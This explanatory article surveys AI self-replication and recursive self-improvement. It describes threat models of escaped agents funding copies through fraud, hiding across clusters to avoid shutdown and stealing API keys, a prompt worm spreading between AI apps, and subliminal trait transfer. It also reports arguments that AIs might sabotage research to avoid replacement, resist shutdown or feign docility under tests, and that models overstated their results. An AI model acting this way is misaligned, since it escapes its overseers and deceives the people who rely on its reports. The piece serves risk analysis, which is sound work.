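
A replicator that can pay for computing power does not have to hijack machines. Zhou and Freeman mention other forms that replication might take, including a model that scams people for computing credits, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

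METR, the group that named rogue replication, had analysed this route in 2024. In its threat model, the weights of a capable AI system get out, perhaps because someone steals them or the developer publishes them. Agents running on those weights earn money, for example through online fraud, and use it to buy or rent chips for more copies, which earn more money. To avoid shutdown, the agents spread across many hidden clusters of computers. Authorities would have to find nearly all the clusters, because any surviving one could rebuild the population. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought that shutting the clusters down would probably be impractical.

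How fast such a population could grow depends on its profits. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that doesn't earn its rent gets cut off, which adds to d, while one that earns twice its rent can support a second copy. But copies that run the same frauds or look for the same online jobs compete with each other, so earnings per copy should fall as the population grows. Growth ends when the average copy just covers its rent, so K depends on how much money there is to be made. Rogue copies would also compete for this money with stronger models that companies run on better hardware. *the next ecology*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the price of a cluster that can run a frontier model at around a million dollars.

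Despite its conclusion about shutdown, METR decided not to prioritize a separate test threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on more general abilities such as adaptation and autonomy. AI companies moved in a similar direction. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it by 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a category that does not hold up releases. Nobody has yet reported a self-supporting population of the kind METR described. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

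### Spreading a persona without the weights

An agent can also spread without copying its model's weights, in which case it is called a persona replicator. It copies only its harness and its persona, meaning the instructions and stored memories that give it a character and goals. The new copy then sends its requests to a commercial model over the internet. Without the weights, the files are small enough to move without attracting attention, and they run on almost any computer. The copy can also use a model far too large to run on any machine it could hijack.

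The copy still needs somebody to pay for the model. *the next ecology* says a model could plausibly earn enough in a month to cover its own subscription. Zhou and Freeman expect more aggressive replicators to be good at stealing API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid service. A malicious prompt can also get its victims to pay. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen and others in which a piece of text spread from one AI-powered application to another by getting each application's model to pass it on. The applications' owners supplied all the computing.

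Persona replicators are seriously vulnerable because every copy depends on a company that can see its requests. If the company learns to recognise the persona, it can close all the accounts at once, raising d sharply for the whole population. The agents could respond by switching to another provider, or to an open-weight model if their harness works with one. Switching would be much harder if providers shared what they knew about such agents.

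### Copies that their owners want

People who own or rent computers start nearly all instances of AI models, either directly or through software that responds to customers' requests. They don't need to break into a computer and usually don't need to transfer the weights again, so starting another instance can take seconds.

In this case the owner sets both b and d, since an instance is as easy to stop as to start. The population follows demand, up to the limit set by chips, electricity and money. Running the 13,000 copies from Palisade's simulator, each on its own pair of rented H100s, would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour, provided 26,000 chips were available. A large company could afford that, and could probably have the copies running well before the 12 hours were up.

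Authorised copies are likely to outnumber rogue ones for some time, and to run on much better hardware. They can also multiply faster than their owners intend if an agent has permission to start more instances and nobody has set a limit. A spending cap outside the agent's control is a simple way to limit their number.

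## How AI systems design and train new AI systems

Copying an AI system only produces more of the same system. Building a better one takes research, and AI now does a large part of that research. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Anthropic and OpenAI define the term differently. In *When AI builds itself*, an account from June 2026, Anthropic reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which does not exist yet. In *Research acceleration*, a report from November, OpenAI uses it for any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and by that definition it is well under way.

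### What AI does at each stage

Making a model starts with ideas, such as a new way to reward good answers during training. Researchers turn an idea into code and test it in small experiments. If it works, they prepare the training data, do the full training run and evaluate the model.

People still choose most of the problems. To see how well models make the smaller decisions, Anthropic went through research sessions from early 2026 and picked out 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model had the better idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This sample favored the models, because the researcher had chosen poorly in every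 case. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were an even mix of the two kinds, the April model would have the better idea on roughly 42% of them.

Coding is the part of AI development that AI has taken over most. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work. Human review has become a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

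Models are also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster. Models succeed much less reliably on ordinary research work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, its agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

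Developers often have one model write training examples for another. In an influential case described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had an intermediate version of its model write many solutions to each problem, then kept about 600,000 correct ones for further training. People still decide what the data should teach, and the method works best where a program can check the answers.

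AI systems are better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 35% of launching tasks. AI systems can also repair failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

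AI also does much of the evaluation, as the research-session test illustrates. But a model judging another from the same family may share its blind spots, and Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which results to trust.

### AI's share of the work and its effect on speed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and either led or collaborated on more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

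Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for measuring this. The rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

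A share of the work also says little about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the relation. If AI takes over a fraction p of a project and does it s times as fast, the whole project goes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up much of the work it does not lead, so the true gain could be considerably higher, but the slowest remaining part always sets a limit.

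In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that output could not have grown so much if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed just as much of it, even instant coding could only double their output. So either the other work has sped up as well, or engineers now produce a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this analysis.

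Anthropic staff give higher estimates when asked directly. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that their output was about four times what it would be without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers such answers very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it.

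### Whether AI can invent a training method

The strongest evidence that agents can run a whole research project comes from an April 2026 Anthropic experiment on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

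*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI ran in October. Models had to find an improvement in training as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

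This comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a published method that worked, and most human researchers who tried to match it from scratch would presumably fail too. But progress in AI depends on someone finding such methods, so a system that rarely finds them cannot yet replace the researchers who do.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and models have improved since July. Still, the failures fit the pattern in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own data, in which agents do best when somebody else has defined success and a computer can check for it.

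### A model of the feedback loop

If AI eventually does all the research, progress will speed up or slow down depending on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI does research faster, but each further improvement takes more research because the easy discoveries come first.

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Let R be all the research done so far. In a common model,

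A = R^r,

where r measures the returns to research. To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI does the research, and after each doubling of A the same chips do it twice as fast. Dividing by 2 gives the time that each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and if r is 0.7, about 1.35 times as long.

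These small differences compound. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take a little over three years with r at 1.2 and nearly 27 years with r at 0.7. In the slower case, the tenth doubling alone takes more than seven years. If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. Software can't be infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point.

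Nobody knows r nearly as precisely as necessary. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, which allows for both a rapid explosion and a steady slowdown. Past data are a poor guide because people did nearly all the research, their effort is hard to measure, and r may change as the easier discoveries run out.

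The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A thousand brilliant researchers with no chips could not find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

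If labour doubles while computing power stays fixed, research speeds up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Putting this into the feedback model raises the break-even value of r from 1 to about 1.8. With r at 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.22 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. But more efficient software might let the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling in efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, the break-even value would return to 1.

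Some experiments take a long time no matter how clever the researcher is. If every new generation needed a three-month training run before it could help build the next, there could be at most four generations a year.

### How much faster progress has become

METR made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the loop in which AI systems help build new ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

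METR's main measure was an Anthropic version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

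METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that means it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. This claim is crucial for recursive self-improvement, and outsiders can't check it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

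Other factors could explain at least part of the change. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new technique can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

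Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training, so software progress has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up easier ideas.

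Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The match is suggestive, but the 12 comes from informal polls and the 10 from rough assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI* works in the other direction, from engineers' speed to overall progress. It estimates that earlier in 2026, engineers working 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

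Tadepalli questions the assumption about computing power. Once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress becomes 3.5 times as fast if labour alone increases tenfold, or if labour and computing power both increase 3.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. METR's finding about training does not settle this, because it does not cover chips used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, limits on computing power for research would slow the loop considerably.

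Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

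### How soon AI could do the whole job

The forecasts with the shortest timelines extrapolate from recent trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that research at Anthropic could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. OpenAI's stated goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028. But Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26% through work that was relatively easy for AI to take over, and the remaining work includes judgement, where models are weakest.

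Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Models may also acquire research taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Even so, Anthropic expects that for a time people will still set directions and check results while AI does most of the rest. It considers full self-improvement plausible but not inevitable.

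Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress shows that models can produce original ideas on very hard problems. But testing an idea about training large models may take many chips and weeks of waiting, whereas a mathematician can test a proof without a data centre.

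Computing power is also central to the case for longer timelines. Ege Erdil, who has researched the economics of AI, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that automated researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

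In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They also think AI's effects on the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Hong (2026) offers some support for the gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

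An AI company also has slow processes, such as code review, so some of this argument applies to the loop. But a company that trains its own models can adopt them without persuading any customers, and can use them in its research before announcing them to the public. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while hospitals and courts change slowly.

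## What a copy or successor inherits, and how selection changes it

Whether a new AI system wants what its parent wants, and so whether the two could become opponents, depends partly on what it inherits.

### Degrees of likeness

The main cases, from most alike to least, are these.

| New system | What it shares with its parent | Where differences come from |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with the same weights and prompt | All of its files | Its place in the world and what happens to it |
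| Copy with the same weights but other instructions or memory | Its abilities and trained habits | Its task, its role and its record of the past |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Most of what the parent's weights encode | Further training |
| Successor trained afresh | Perhaps some training data and methods | New weights and often a new design |

(Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples.)

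Even exact copies that receive the same input soon diverge, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

Copies of the same model can still work against each other. A buyer and a seller might both use agents that run on the same weights, and the agents would bargain against each other because they are instructed to. A company's old model might also work well with a new one that shares none of its weights, if both have the same task.

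### How identical copies can be rivals

Two copies with the same goal can still disagree if the goal refers to whoever holds it, as "my score" and "my survival" do. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an AI that aims to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, so a copy with the same goal would be a competitor.

Suppose copies A and B share 100 hours of machine time, and each can make one paper clip an hour. If both want the world to contain as many paper clips as possible, they have no reason to argue over the hours, because every division produces 100 paper clips. If B gets a machine that is twice as fast, A will willingly give all its hours to B.

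Now suppose that the goal of both is "maximise the number of paper clips that I make". A and B would each like all 100 hours. A will not give B any time, even if B is faster and the total number of paper clips would rise. If they start with 50 hours each, and A can take over B's share by spending ten hours on sabotage, A makes 90 paper clips instead of 50. The total falls from 100 to 90, but B's paper clips don't count towards A's goal.

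Salib expects such goals to be the default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does itself. An AI that got a reward whenever anyone made a paper clip would learn very little. It is less clear that language models would develop such goals by default. Developers run many instances of a model during training and use the results to adjust one set of weights, so a habit that earns reward spreads to all future instances. It isn't obvious whether "my score" would then mean the score of the instance or of the model. An operator can easily create rivalry between instances anyway, for example by giving each one its own target and shutting down those that miss it.

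### What passes through training data

A model can also shape a successor by writing some of its training data, which developers already use models to do. People can read the data and remove anything they don't want the successor to learn, but this doesn't always work.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiments. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for instance, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats, and may even answer in the style of a cat lover. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models,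 and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

The teacher and student need to share a starting point, meaning that they were the same model, or nearly so, before the teacher acquired its trait. When Cloud and colleagues used a student from a different base model, the effect mostly disappeared. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is

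d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher whenever their outputs differ, even if the input is only a list of numbers. The calculation would not apply if the two models started from unrelated weights, because d would be large and would no longer represent the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, the danger is smaller when developers train all of a model's weights. Either way, hidden traits are more likely to pass to a fine-tuned descendant than to a successor with new weights.

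A successor that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its training. Hintze trained one such model only on samples from its parent, a small language model called Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The child learned to match the probability the parent gave to every possible next token. After 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, it had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. It retained more of the facts that the parent predicted most confidently, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. But the child could reproduce almost perfectly the short program for making the next generation, because that program appeared repeatedly in its training. A lineage of this kind could keep reproducing while losing most of its ancestor's knowledge.

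### Why proof is not enough for an AI to trust its successor

An AI that pursues a goal has reason to make sure its successor will pursue the same goal. It has to judge how the successor makes decisions rather than work out everything it will do, because a successor it could predict that completely would hardly be an improvement.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to formalize this mathematically. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, the agent does something only if it can prove that doing so is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, creates a problem for this version.

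Löb's theorem applies to formal theories that can express arithmetic and prove facts about their own proofs. For any such theory T and any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself. So T can prove that its own proofs of P are sound only if it can prove P anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove P. It therefore proves its own consistency, since adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T proves P.

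This is how the theorem blocks a parent agent from approving a successor:

1. The parent acts only on a proof in T that the action is safe. Building the successor is an action, so the parent needs a proof that it is safe.
2. The successor follows the same rule, also using T. The parent therefore knows that if the successor takes some action b, it will have a proof in T that b is safe.
3. To conclude that b really is safe, the parent has to prove in T that "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every action that the successor might consider, because it cannot foresee which ones will come up.
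4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence about b only if T can prove that b is safe. The parent would therefore need a proof that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones.
5. No sound theory provides such a proof, so the parent cannot approve the successor, even though the successor applies the parent's own standard.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor can then approve only an agent with a still weaker theory, and after enough generations the theory is too weak to support much reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

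Another way is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent satisfied with 99.9% confidence doesn't need T to certify itself. This alone does not show that such agents would preserve their goals over many generations, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

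Löb's theorem therefore rules out a particular kind of guarantee, but not weaker grounds for trust. People rely on arithmetic without a proof from within arithmetic that it is consistent, and AI companies release models based on tests. In practice, though, a test can miss a goal that becomes apparent only later.

### Whether an AI would refuse to build a successor

Salib argues that this difficulty could deter an AI from building a successor. A more capable AI with different goals would threaten its parent for the same reasons that it would threaten people. The argument assumes only that the parent acts as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it has feelings about the threat.

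A parent might try to solve the problem by training the successor on the same objective that people used to train the parent. Salib replies that a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. After training, when the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

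The same thing could happen between generations. An AI that people trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its more capable successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting is quicker and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a dangerous failure for a parent that values bending metal. The parent could not copy its real goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody can read.

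Salib concludes that the order in which an AI acquires abilities matters. Seeing the danger looks easiest, building a better AI looks harder, and building one that reliably shares its parent's goals looks harder still. An AI of roughly human ability would then see the danger before it could remove it, so progress should level off at about that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

The usual view is that an AI would accept the risk of ending up with different goals in order to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that being smarter helps, but thinks the risk can outweigh the benefit.

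An AI might instead change itself a little at a time and undo any change that altered its goals. Salib answers that the altered AI would not want to undo the change, because it would want to protect its new goals. The AI might be able to stop just before its goals changed, but probably only if it could read its own weights well enough to predict the change.

Some ways of improving an AI are less likely to change its goals. Running the same weights on faster chips makes an AI more capable without retraining it, and Salib accepts that this is relatively low-risk, although extreme speed might change what the AI prioritises. Making more copies also keeps the goals the same, which helps as long as those goals do not refer to the AI that holds them. But Salib adds that a large group of agents, like a corporation or a government, can do things that none of its members wanted.

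The biggest gap in the argument is that people currently decide whether to build the next model. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to stop people from building it, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But an AI that people will replace whatever it does may do better to help build its successor and try to influence the successor's goals. So far AI research has sped up, with AI doing more of the work. This does not refute Salib's account of what a self-interested AI would do, but it gives no sign that current models are holding research back to protect themselves.

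### How selection could favour selfish AIs

The goals of a population of AI systems can change even if nobody tries to change them, because some systems multiply faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Any population that meets these conditions evolves, whether or not it is alive. Even models trained from scratch can resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked.

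The Price equation describes the result. If z is the amount of some trait that an individual has and w is the number of offspring it leaves, the average amount of the trait changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where bars indicate averages. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term covers changes between parents and their offspring, and perfect copying makes it zero.

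Hendrycks compares agents whose rule is "don't break the law" with agents whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The less scrupulous agents have more options, so they should do slightly better on average. If they start as 1% of the population and leave 10% more copies than the others in each generation, they make up 99% after about 96 generations. With human generations of 25 years, that would take about 2,400 years. At one generation an hour, roughly the pace of the slower transfers in the experiments by Air and colleagues, it would take about four days.

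Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would die out, because lions that carried it would have fewer cubs. Hendrycks expects competition to put similar pressure on AI, because companies and armies that hand more decisions to effective and ruthless agents will beat those that don't, and agents that resist being switched off will last longer. A few developers who build kinder AIs will not change this if other developers' AIs outcompete theirs.

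Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how such AIs would treat people, but the same logic applies to how they would treat each other. Worker bees die defending their hive because this helps their relatives spread the genes they share. Two AI instances with identical weights are even more closely related, so an instance that shuts itself down to save two others leaves more copies of its weights than if it had let them be lost. Selection could therefore favour loyalty within a lineage and ruthlessness towards other lineages, even if training had given each copy a goal about itself.

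### Breeding AIs and letting them run wild

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that people are selecting the AIs. Lewontin's conditions apply to both dog breeding and evolution in the wild, but Hendrycks bases his expectation of selfishness on evolution in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. AI developers likewise decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and leaving slightly different copies of itself.

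Boudry and Friederich do not claim that this makes AI safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. A selfish AI might also pretend to be docile to pass its developers' tests, but they reply that this objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but training might produce some selfishness in other ways, and selection could then favour the systems that hid it best. They also accept that Hendrycks's conclusion could well hold if AIs "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human control.

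Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in an April 2026 paper that breeding AIs could itself lead to a loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises two of their reasons in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers have mostly selected for traits that don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which helps an AI escape. Imperfect control over reproduction also selects most strongly for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that developers judge complex AI systems mostly by how they behave, so tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

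Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing genetics. This shows that breeders can succeed without understanding how an animal works, but it does not address the point about intelligence, since no dog could work out what its breeder was selecting for and act accordingly.

The two sides agree more about what to do. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry also expects that people would need domesticated AIs to hunt down feral ones. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators still have no measurable way to tell when a system has moved from human-controlled breeding to open competition.

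Müller and colleagues cite the replication experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as evidence that the threat is close. But evolution needs inherited variation as well as replication, and the copies in Air and colleagues' tests had identical weights.

### Evolution in language models

Hintze tested three ways language models might reproduce with such variation. In one, the teaching method, a child model learns from its parent's output. The other two used much smaller models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, so that Hintze could follow them for many generations.

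In one method, a model writes out a "genome", a short program that creates and trains a new model. The new model learns to write out the same program, and any errors it makes in copying are the mutations. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 characters long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. One, for example, saved the new model under a name the next step didn't recognise. After Hintze added some text the program ignored, harmless mutations in that text passed to children and grandchildren.

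Hintze then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier and gave each model the same amount of computing power for training and producing offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Most mutations were harmful, so accurate copiers left more working offspring, and selection lowered the mutation rate. In an earlier run that rewarded only speed, a mutant that barely trained its model was chosen as the parent 99 times out of 100. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

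In one of Hintze's longer runs, which followed a single line of descent, the line carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly. A safety rule that didn't help an AI reproduce could decay in the same way, and one that hindered reproduction would probably disappear sooner.

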